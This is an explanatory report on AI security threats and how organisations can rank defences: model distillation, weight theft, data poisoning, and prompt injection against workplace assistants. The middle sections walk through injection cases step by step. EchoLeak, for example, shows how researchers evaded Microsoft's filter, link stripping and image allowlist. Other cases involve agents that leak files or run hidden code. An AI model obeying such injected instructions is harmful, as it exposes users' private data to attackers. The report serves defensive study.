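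For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts and ranked what the field should do next. Deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first in importance. Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Neither technical measure is among the six that the participants considered most cost-effective.

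The ranking is a guide to expert opinion, but not a wholly independent one. The paper shares authors with the 2024 report, and three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories. The paper discloses this and went through outside review.

A cheaper measure is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the model, so that copying such a large file takes a long time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying it would take about 11.6 days, which gives staff a chance to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data this way. The limit doesn't help if the thief can change it or walk out with a disk. It also doesn't prevent distillation, which uses the text answers that the model normally sends to users.

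### Three developers with different priorities

A frontier laboratory, one that builds the most capable models, should put weight theft first and distillation close behind. Distillation happens far more often, but each campaign captures only part of what the model can do, and the laboratory can reduce the damage by releasing a better model. In the MiniMax campaign, that advantage was brief, because MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to Anthropic's new model within 24 hours of its release. Stolen weights could give a hostile state a dangerous capability all at once, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

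For a small firm with one specialised classifier, extraction is usually the main threat. Any customer can copy a model of leaf diseases for $1,000, and a state is unlikely to break in to steal it. The firm is also less able to recover than a large laboratory with many products, because it may have nothing else to sell if a rival undercuts its crop-disease service. It should still protect its weights with ordinary measures, such as private storage and separate logins for each employee, because a badly configured server would let a rival take the model for free.

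A small firm with a specialised product can often predict how honest customers will use it, which makes copying easier to spot. For example, a farm adviser might send 40 photos a day in summer. If an account sends 5,000 photos of every known disease in January, the firm has good reason to call the customer. Frontier laboratories find copying harder to spot because their customers use the models for almost everything.

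When a firm publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to extract the model, and the licence may even allow others to distil it. The firm may make its money from hosting, supporting or adapting the model for clients. Its remaining secrets are the training data, unreleased models and versions trained on clients' records. Integrity matters more than secrecy for the published file, because someone could plant a backdoor in a copy and upload it under a similar name. The firm can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the real file so that users can check their downloads.

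### Raising the cost of copying

Rate limits make a copier use more accounts:

accounts needed = exchanges per day / daily limit per account

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. If each account had been limited to 100 exchanges a day, the campaign would have needed 30,000 accounts. Getting that many would be difficult, but Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 at once. If each account cost $10 to set up, the copier would pay $300,000 instead of $35,000, and would pay again whenever Anthropic banned them all. A limit that low would also block honest programmers whose AI agents make hundreds of requests a day.

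Account checks make false accounts more expensive and shorter-lived. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as use around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum, and accounts that act together. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to prove their identity. But a stolen access key belongs to a real company that has already passed the checks, and resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

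Restricting outputs reduces what the copier learns from each answer. The crop-disease firm can return only the name of the disease, or round its probabilities to the nearest 10%. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. One of the accused laboratories tested more than 12,000 ways of requesting the full reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Restrictions also keep useful information from honest users. For example, a farmer may want to know whether the model's probability is 55% or 99% before he sprays a field.

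The US agencies go further and suggest that developers secretly vary the answers they give to suspected copiers, or switch them to a weaker model, in effect poisoning the copiers' training data. The agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of copying may have no such checks and could rely on worse answers without knowing it. Developers should therefore use these secret measures only when the evidence of copying is strong, and ask other customers they suspect to identify themselves.

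Watermarking helps a developer recognise a copy. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 from the favoured group, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count of 580, five standard deviations higher, is very unlikely to be chance. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a detectable trace of the watermark. The copier can weaken this trace by rewording the answers or mixing in other data. Even a clear result only gives the developer evidence for a complaint.

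No control can fully prevent extraction while the developer sells useful answers, because a copier can pay for the same answers as an honest customer. But a developer can make copying unattractive. The crop-disease firm could raise the rival's costs from $1,000 to close to the $150,000 that independent labelling would cost, or delay the copy until the firm has a better model. Neither requires defences that could withstand a campaign of 151 million queries.

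### Poisoned training data and memorised text

Frontier laboratories should take poisoning of their original training data seriously but rank it below copying. They train on web pages that strangers can write, and the experiments described earlier found that a few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple backdoor. However, a poisoner has to wait months for a result that later training may weaken, while someone distilling a model gets useful answers immediately. Poisoning can rank first for a firm that publishes its weights, because the firm has less to keep secret and can't recall a poisoned model from everyone who has downloaded it.

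Companies that train on transcripts from resellers face a similar risk. They don't know who wrote the requests or whether someone altered the answers, so a reseller could plant a backdoor in several companies' models at once.

Language models can also repeat passages from their training data word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) recovered more than 10,000 such passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries. This attack usually matters least to a developer that trains on public web pages, because anyone can already read most of them. It matters much more if the developer trains on customers' conversations or private documents. If a model repeats long passages from copyrighted books, that can also help their publishers in court. Removing duplicates from the data before training costs little and reduces the problem, because models are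 more likely to memorise text that appears many times.

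## Organisations that buy AI: prompt injection and suppliers

Extraction and weight theft can ruin an AI developer but hardly affect its customers. For example, a law firm, a town council or a manufacturer with 20 employees may train no models but pay for an assistant, a language model connected to its email, shared files and customer records. If a rival distils that model, the supplier loses sales, but the customer's assistant works as well as before.

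Privacy attacks on training data are mostly the supplier's concern too, because the assistant usually doesn't learn from the buyer's files. When an employee asks a question, software searches the files and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), so a client's name may appear in the prompt without being stored in the model's parameters. The buyer's records become training data only if the supplier trains on its customers' conversations or the buyer fine-tunes a model, as almost half the practitioners in the 2023 survey did.

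The buyer's own problems start with what goes into the prompt. Strangers can send text that ends up there, and the assistant may add private files that the employee didn't need. Staff can also paste confidential documents into a tool that their employer hasn't approved.

### How an email can make an assistant disclose files

In January 2025, the company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. As Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025), which takes its title from the flaw's name, the attack worked like this:

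1. An outsider emails an employee. The message reads like an ordinary business request but contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files and puts them all in the prompt.
3. The model follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains confidential details from the files.
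4. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the details in it, to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. The researchers got past all three of Microsoft's protections. A filter looked for instructions aimed at the assistant, so they worded theirs as if for a human reader. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed one way of writing them. It also loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from elsewhere.

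Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks using it and that customers had nothing to install. But for about four months before the fix, customers had a flaw they could neither see nor patch, and they could control only how much Copilot could read.

The best-documented case of 2026, SearchLeak, also involved Copilot. The security company Varonis disclosed it in June. The attacker's instruction was part of a link to a real microsoft.com address. If an employee clicked on the link, Copilot searched their email, calendar and files and leaked what it found through an image request. According to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026), the request went out through Microsoft's Bing, and the attack could reach one-time login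 codes for other accounts. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Varonis disclosed it, and there was no public evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Published severity scores are a poor guide to how much these flaws matter to a particular buyer. They don't account for what a law firm, for example, keeps in its shared folders, and they can differ between scorers. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 but also labelled it critical, and the database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

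Criminals have started trying prompt injection, though nobody has published a good estimate of how often it works. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google scanned an archive of public web pages and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. The percentage doesn't show how many there were, and the scan didn't cover email. Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at AI agents that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

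In October 2026 the email-security company Barracuda described phishing emails that each contained a dangerous attachment for the employee and hidden text that could make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

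Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, attributes EchoLeak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". The assistant had access to private data, read text from an attacker, and had a way to send data out. If any one of these is missing, the attack can't deliver private data to an outsider.

| What the buyer removes | Example | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The law firm's assistant reads letters from opponents but can't open client files | It can't compare a letter with the case file |
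| Untrusted text | The council's assistant ignores email from outside | It can't summarise residents' complaints |
| A way out | The manufacturer's assistant can't send email, open links or load outside images | They have to send messages and open links themselves |

Blocking the ways an assistant can send data out is often the defence that limits its usefulness least. A law firm buys an assistant largely to read client files and opponents' letters together, but rarely needs it to load images from unknown websites. Amazon fixed a similar vulnerability in its business assistant by no longer displaying clickable links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

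Closing an exit also works however the attacker words the instruction, whereas a filter has to recognise each version. If a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

But companies can easily overlook a route by which data can leave. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a calendar invitation that made Google's assistant write a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could read that event. Google has since fixed the flaw. Data could also leak through a shared folder or a customer-support ticket, since outsiders may be able to read those too.

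Lists of approved websites can also fail. In January 2026, researchers got Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working on a user's files, to upload a confidential document to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own file service. The agent's restrictions allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was approved, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. The Copilot attacks likewise used Teams and Bing. Approving a site is therefore safe only if attackers can't receive data through it.

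The buyer may also have no way of its own to stop stolen data from leaving. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT, sent data out from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. Buyers should ask suppliers which outgoing connections can be switched off.

If an assistant has to send data out to do its job, the buyer can separate private data from untrusted text instead. The council could use one assistant for residents' letters and another for case files. Playtech's *Prompt injection în companie* points out that internal documents aren't automatically safe, because staff may copy outside material into them. If a social worker saves a resident's attachment in the case folder, the case-file assistant will read it.

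Some attacks work even if the assistant has no way to send data out. Barracuda also found an invoice email with hidden text telling the assistant to add an urgent task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusts the summary could then pay the attacker. A small manufacturer may be more likely to lose money this way than to have files stolen. Staff can prevent it by phoning the supplier on a number they already have to confirm the change, which also stops payment fraud that doesn't involve AI.

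A person has to approve an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test in which the agent Manus ran code hidden in an email and warned its owner only afterwards. Manus's maker has since fixed the flaw.

### Excessive permissions

An AI office assistant can usually open whatever its user can. Suppose the law firm has 40,000 client files and each solicitor works on 60 of them. An attacker who hijacks one solicitor's assistant can search all 40,000 if the shared drive is open to all staff, but at most 60 if solicitors can open only the files they work on.

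Loose permissions may have done little harm for years because few people went looking through old folders, but an assistant can search them in seconds. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* says that many small IT teams had treated tidying permissions as a job to finish after installing Copilot. It is safer to tidy them before installation, or at least to start with payroll, disciplinary records and any file containing passwords.

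Narrower permissions also help against other attacks. A thief who logs in as a solicitor, for example, will find less if the solicitor can open only 60 files. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) mapped the possible attacks on a hospital assistant, from stolen passwords to prompt injection. They found that many of the routes passed through the same few points, so a control at one of these points could block several attacks. The analysis used estimated scores for a model system, so it doesn't measure how often attackers use each route.

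### Staff who paste in confidential data

Employees can disclose secrets even when there is no attacker. Akamai's *Prompt Leaking Risks and Prevention Guide* gives the example of Samsung staff who pasted confidential source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT in 2023. Once the text reaches an outside service, the employer can't control how long the service keeps it or whether the service trains on it.

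The risk depends on which version of a product staff use, as well as on the brand. A flaw called Reprompt let an attacker take data from the consumer version of Copilot after one click, but didn't affect businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Employees who used personal Copilot accounts at work were therefore exposed, even if their employer had paid for the business version. SearchLeak affected the business version five months later, so paying for that version reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

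Banning unapproved tools is hard to enforce when everyone has a phone. As in hospitals, providing an approved tool probably works better, along with a short list of what staff must never put into any other tool. Every organisation's list should include passwords, and a law firm's should also include client information. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from what users type.

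### Downloaded models, plug-ins and code libraries

An organisation that does not train its own AI models may still run software from suppliers it does not know. If a council hires a contractor to build a chatbot for residents, the contractor may download a free model, add some plug-ins and use dozens of code libraries. An attacker who tampers with any of these can attack the council through the chatbot, without sending the council anything directly.

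A downloaded model includes a tokenizer as well as its weights. The tokenizer is a table that converts text into numbered tokens and the model's output back into text. An attacker who changes entries in the table can alter what the chatbot receives or displays without changing the weights. ControlPlane warns that such tampering survives fine-tuning and works even in file formats designed to be safer to open. The fingerprint check described earlier catches altered copies, but not tampering by the publisher.

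A malicious code library can run as soon as someone installs it and collect every password and access key it can find, according to CloudSEK's *AI Supply Chain Security*. The stolen passwords and keys still work after the library is deleted, so the contractor also has to replace them.

Plug-ins often run with the assistant's permissions. In the Claude Cowork demonstration, the hidden instructions were in a "skill", a file of directions that users share online. Researchers have also shown that one browser extension could take over the AI features of five products, including Chrome and Edge (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants*, 2026). An employee can install an extension in a minute, so it makes sense for organisations to block all extensions except a few approved ones.

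Many contractors get their models from Hugging Face, which hosts nearly three million public model repositories. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working passwords and keys in Hugging Face's public datasets. Some would let a stranger change software that millions of people install. Ayrey's company sells tools for finding such secrets, but it shared the results with Hugging Face before publishing them.

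In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Techdirt). According to Ayrey, the intrusion involved stolen keys. The break-in doesn't necessarily mean that anyone altered the models hosted there, and buyers can check their downloads against fingerprints recorded before July.

### Who else reads the prompt

The company that sells an assistant may not run the model behind it. Some products send each prompt to a router, a service that forwards it to one of several hosting companies, often the cheapest. Every company along the way can read the prompt.

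Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, tested what happens to prompts on these routes. Between July and November 2026, his team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake passwords, access keys and web addresses. Each fake secret, or canary, appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have seen that prompt.

The test found signs of intruders at at least three hosting companies. In the worst case, thieves stole about 200 keys. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that they tried some of them within hours. Some resellers also read and kept customers' prompts. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened web addresses from more than half the prompts sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked "no data collection"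 or "zero data retention", the share was about two-thirds.

OpenRouter, one of the routers, dropped three hosting companies in response, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. It also stopped offering zero retention on 125 connections to models until they pass a check, in some cases as a precaution. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that the test doesn't show that every AI provider leaks.

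Moore advises organisations to run models on their own equipment where possible, and otherwise to deal directly with a major provider. Running models in-house suits a buyer with security staff. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers found 36,769 AI systems open to the internet, and only 2% asked for a login at the web address. Some may have been public on purpose or had other protection. Even so, a small manufacturer that sets up its own server could easily expose more than a large supplier would.

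### What a contract can and can't secure

A buyer can ask for specific promises about its data, but can only partly check whether the supplier keeps them.

| Promise to ask for | What the buyer can check | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the buyer's data | The contract and the account settings | What went into the supplier's next model |
| Deletion after 30 days | Whether old chats disappear from the account | Copies in logs and backups |
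| A list of every company that handles prompts | Whether the list names the hosting company | Whether the list is complete |
| Prompt notice of any breach | Whether notices arrive on time | Breaches the supplier hasn't noticed |
| Separation from other customers | An independent auditor's report | Flaws the auditor didn't look for |

The last two gaps have already mattered in practice. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the three hosting companies in Moore's test didn't know about the intruders until Dragos told them. A promise to report breaches would therefore have produced no report. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how one account could use a shared service inside ChatGPT to send instructions to another account's agent and collect the owner's email. OpenAI fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

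The contract should also cover what the supplier sends to the buyer's agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. It also reports that the company has said it will stop.

Buyers can plant their own canaries, including free ones, but a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that nobody is stealing their prompts. If thieves read and used one prompt in 200, a buyer that sent 100 canaries would have about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of getting no alert. It would need to send about 600 to have a 95% chance of detecting the theft.

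Compensation may be small even when the supplier is clearly at fault, because many software contracts limit it to a year's fees. If the manufacturer has such a contract and pays $30 a month for each of its 20 employees, the supplier would owe it at most $7,200 for a diverted payment of $60,000.

### A regulated bank and a firm with no security staff

Regulation gives a large buyer bargaining power. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts. A bank must also secure the right to inspect and audit any supplier whose services support important functions. A supplier that wants banks as customers has to accept such terms, whereas the manufacturer usually has to take the standard contract or go elsewhere.

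Better terms wouldn't have protected the bank from EchoLeak, though, since an auditor could have missed what Microsoft's own safeguards missed. The bank also has far more files and connected systems to restrict. If approving a new tool takes six months, some staff will probably use an unapproved one in the meantime. The bank's security team can test assistants with harmless injections before connecting them to customer records, and again when the supplier changes the product.

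The manufacturer can't do this, but it has much less to protect. If it has ten shared folders, the owner can check in an afternoon who can open each one. It should buy the business version of an assistant directly from a large supplier, leave plug-ins off, and never let the assistant make payments. If it can't find a setting that blocks outside links and images, it can keep the assistant disconnected from its email and files and have staff paste in the few messages they want summarised. An injected instruction could still distort the summary, but the assistant would have no mailbox or customer records to search.

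## Methods for ranking threats on a limited budget

The manufacturer can take most of these precautions in a few days. Larger organisations usually have more worthwhile controls to choose from than money to pay for them. A hospital might want stronger logins, a record of who changes its training data, tidier file permissions and tests of its diagnostic models, but have the budget for only two of them. It can choose in six steps:

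1. List every AI system in use, including those inside bought software and the chatbots that staff use on their own accounts.
2. For each system, cross out the attacks for which no outsider or likely insider has the necessary access.
3. For the remaining attacks, estimate how often they would succeed in a year and what each success would cost. Write both as ranges.
4. List the available controls, with the full cost of each and its effect on each attack.
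5. Buy controls in order of loss avoided per dollar, stopping when the money runs out or the next control costs more than it saves.
6. Repeat the exercise when anyone's access changes.

Many organisations would struggle with the first step. Only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them, according to a 2025 World Economic Forum report that Gekker and colleagues cite.

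When an organisation rules out an attack, it should write down why, so that someone can check the reason next year. For example, a hospital might rule out an attack because only its own scanners can send images to the model, but that stops being true once patients can upload scans. An employee counts as a likely insider if their normal job gives them the access an attack needs and they have a plausible motive, or if a criminal could easily steal their login.

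Each purchase changes the value of the remaining controls. If fraud costs a shop $100,000 a year, one control might stop 60% of it and another 50%. After the shop buys the first, $40,000 of fraud remains, so the second saves about $20,000 instead of $50,000.

Choosing controls by losses avoided per dollar can also go wrong when one control would use up most of the budget. Suppose an organisation has $20,000 to spend. A $2,000 control would avoid $30,000 of losses, and a $20,000 control would avoid $100,000. The cheaper one avoids more per dollar, but buying it leaves too little for the other, which would avoid more than three times as much. An organisation with only a few controls to consider can easily compare every combination it can afford.

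### The Treasury framework

The US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. It adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to finance, and more than 100 financial organisations helped develop it. Using it is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

The framework contains 230 control objectives, each a policy, process or practical step, such as a rule on what staff may type into an outside chatbot. How many apply to a firm depends on how far it has adopted AI. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) describes the four stages of adoption, and FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the number of objectives at each.

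| Stage | How the firm uses AI | Control objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Not in critical functions or business decisions | 21 |
| Minimal | For non-critical tasks, without sensitive data or contact with customers | 126 |
| Evolving | To influence some outcomes, but not critical decisions | 193 |
| Embedded | To make decisions by itself in critical functions | 230 |

A firm finds its stage with a questionnaire on six topics, including its use of outside suppliers and the sensitivity of its data. It starts with the statements for the Embedded stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where any statement fits. FTI Consulting points out a problem with the order of work, because the firm can't answer the questionnaire without knowing where it uses AI, and listing those uses is itself one of the control objectives. A bank should therefore make at least a rough list first.

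FTI Consulting uses the example of an imaginary bank that has a customer chatbot and gives all its staff ChatGPT. It treats the choice between the Minimal and Evolving stages as a matter of judgement and recommends Evolving, which adds 67 objectives. KPMG's definitions seem to leave less room for judgement, because a bank at the Minimal stage has no AI that deals with customers.

The US Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes the framework as suitable for institutions of any size. But a firm's stage depends on how it uses AI, and one matching statement is enough to place it in a stage. A small credit union with a single model that declines card payments by itself could be placed in the Embedded stage, with the same 230 objectives as a multinational bank.

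American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* notes that sorting controls by stage keeps banks from wasting money on controls they don't yet need. But it doesn't rank the 193 objectives for a bank at the Evolving stage. The objectives cover fairness and transparency as well as security, and 81 of the full 230 concern governance. KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells help with it, states that the framework is not a risk assessment. The framework is probably most useful at step 4, as a checklist of controls a bank may have missed. For each objective, a companion guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence that they work.

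NIST is preparing something similar for all industries. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as an initial preliminary draft in December and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. The draft adds AI considerations to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, which is also voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. An organisation that already uses the older framework could therefore extend the records it has. However, the details will probably change, and some of the draft covers using AI to improve security rather than attacks on AI.

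### Finding the weak points in one system

Nagaraja and Bahsi offer a way to compare controls for a single system built around a language model. In their hospital example, they split each attack into getting access and then using it. They score how easy each step is with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 10-point scale for rating software flaws:

ease = 8.22 × distance × complexity × privileges × user action

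Each factor is a number below 1 and is smaller when the attack is harder. For example, an attack that works over the internet gets a higher distance factor than one that requires physical access. The method uses the easiest step if the attacker can choose between several, and the hardest if the attacker needs all of them. Nagaraja and Bahsi then add a fixed amount for the harm done.

Researchers considered five ways an attacker could get access for a prompt injection: stealing a login, taking over a user's device, misusing a legitimate account, stealing an access key, or intercepting the connection. They then tested different sets of controls. They rated cost from 1 (a minor change of settings) to 4 (a programme across the whole organisation).

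| Controls | Ease of getting access | Ease of injecting | Overall score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Secure users' devices only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Secure all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Screen and restructure prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Secure all five and have a person approve important actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

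Securing one way into a system helps only a little, because the attacker can use the next easiest. Adding human approval to the five access controls doesn't lower the score, and Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a useful warning against paying twice for the same protection. But the result follows from scoring each attack only by its harder step, which undervalues a second layer of defence. If access controls stopped half of all attacks and human approval stopped half of the rest, only a quarter would succeed.

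The cost levels are also hard to use in a budget. Securing all five entry points is rated 2–3 for cost, so it looks no more expensive than securing users' devices alone, which is rated 3. But the 2–3 range applies to each control separately, and the hospital would have to pay for several. It would need prices in dollars to calculate the loss avoided per dollar.

The method also can't rank one threat above another. Nagaraja and Bahsi scored 15 types of attack, and 13 of them got 7.5. They accept this and recommend using the scores mainly to compare a system before and after adding controls. The scores don't reflect logging and alerts, which can reduce the damage from an attack but don't make it harder to carry out.

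### Attacker records and expert opinion

A security team can rank threats without estimating losses by using the hospital tiers of Rahi and colleagues, which rank attack techniques by how common they are and how hard they are to detect. The tiers underrate attacks that leave few traces, because few of them are recorded. Reconnaissance, the quiet study of a target before a break-in, has no techniques in the top two tiers, but Rahi and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean defenders can ignore it. Model extraction would probably rank low for the same reason.

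Gekker and colleagues relied on experts instead. Fourteen people at a workshop rated the importance of possible projects in AI security, and seven others estimated the effort each would take. The researchers also counted the serious efforts already under way. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Ranking controls by importance gives very different results from ranking them by cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing scored 42.73 for importance but only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. A public collection of security guidance scored 8.75 for importance and had the highest cost-effectiveness, at 2.29. An organisation that ranks controls by importance alone can spend its whole budget on one difficult project and neglect several easy ones.

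A buyer shouldn't copy the scores, however, because they are about what governments, AI laboratories and funders should do for the whole field. Dividing by the number of existing efforts makes sense for a funder, who wants to avoid repeating other people's work. But existing efforts can be a reason for a buyer to choose a control, since one that many companies already sell is likely to be cheaper and better tested.

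| Method | What it ranks | What an organisation must add |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury framework | Control objectives, by stage of AI adoption | Likely attacks, losses and an order within each stage |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | Sets of controls for one system | Frequencies, losses and prices |
| Rahi and colleagues | Techniques to detect | Losses, prices and attacks that leave few traces |
| Gekker and colleagues | Projects for the whole field | Its own systems, attackers, losses and prices |

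### Ordinary security or AI controls first

Security specialists disagree about whether an organisation should finish its ordinary security before it pays for controls specific to AI. Ordinary controls protect an organisation's other systems as well as its AI, which is one reason most hospitals should start with them. Gekker and colleagues also advise extending proven security practices to AI and developing new ones only where AI requires them.

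Nagaraja and Bahsi's results seem to support this, since securing access lowered the score more than screening prompts did. But they assume that the attacker must first get access in one of the five ways. The outsider in EchoLeak only had to send an email, without logging in, so stronger logins would not have stopped the attack.

The answer therefore depends on how the attacker reaches the system.

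| How the attacker reaches the system | Examples | What to fund first |
|---|---|---|
| By breaking in | Weight theft, changing sensor readings on a control network | Logins, software updates, separate networks |
| Through an input that outsiders may use | Evading a fraud model, emailing an assistant, fake clicks, copying a model through a paid account | Limits on the input, or on what the system can do with it |
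| Through their job | Poisoning by an employee | Records of changes, test data that few people can edit |

An organisation that lacks basic security should nearly always fix that first. A small US financial firm could use the US Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Specific Goals* (2026), a short set of ordinary security practices that are a step towards what US law already requires of regulated firms. But once an organisation has good logins, backups and updates, another general security product may save it very little. A bank that loses money to evasion every day could then gain more from adversarial training.

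The dispute matters less for cheap controls. Blocking outside images in an assistant or counting only one click per account costs so little that there is no reason to wait until the rest of the security programme is complete. Projects that need specialists and months of work, such as retraining a model to resist evasion, do compete with ordinary security for money.

### Numbers or coarse ranks

Few organisations have good data on attacks against their AI, so estimates at step 3 will contain a lot of guesswork. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues for using numbers even when data is lacking, though some people conclude that it is more honest to label each risk low, medium or high. The paper covers the harm people could do with AI models rather than attacks on the models, but data on that harm is also scarce.

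Advocates of numerical risk estimates prefer them to verbal ones mainly because numbers can be proved wrong. If an expert predicts that losses will rise "significantly", nobody can later check whether the prediction was right, but they can check a prediction that losses will rise tenfold. Numbers also show where people disagree. Two managers may both call an attack "likely" when one means once a month and the other means once in five years.

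Murray and colleagues break each risk into parts that experts can estimate separately:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The experts give a most likely value and a range for each part. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. A spreadsheet can run a simple one.

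The simulation gives a narrower range than multiplying the extremes. Suppose a shop is 90% confident that an attack would succeed between 1 and 10 times a year, and equally confident that each success would cost between $10,000 and $100,000. Multiplying the lowest values and then the highest gives an annual loss of $10,000 to $1 million. But both are unlikely to be at their extremes in the same year. If they are independent and each follows a common skewed distribution (the lognormal), the 90% range for the annual loss is about $20,000 to $510,000. The average is about $163,000, well above the median of $100,000, because a few very expensive outcomes pull it up. The shop should use the average to decide what a control is worth.

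People may forget how much of this is guesswork. Gekker and colleagues converted their experts' ratings from a scale of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts. If ten experts all rate a project 4, it scores 10. If three of them change their rating to 5, it scores 37, although the average on the original scale rises only from 4.0 to 4.3. A reader who sees scores of 42.73 and 35.54 could easily think that the experts had measured a real difference.

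Coarse ranks can mislead, especially when people multiply them. Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and rank risks by the product. Suppose one attack happens ten times a year and costs $1,000 each time, so it scores 3 for likelihood and 1 for severity. Another happens once in ten years and costs $1 million, so it scores 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity. Both get a 3 overall, but the expected annual loss is $10,000 for the first and $100,000 for the second.

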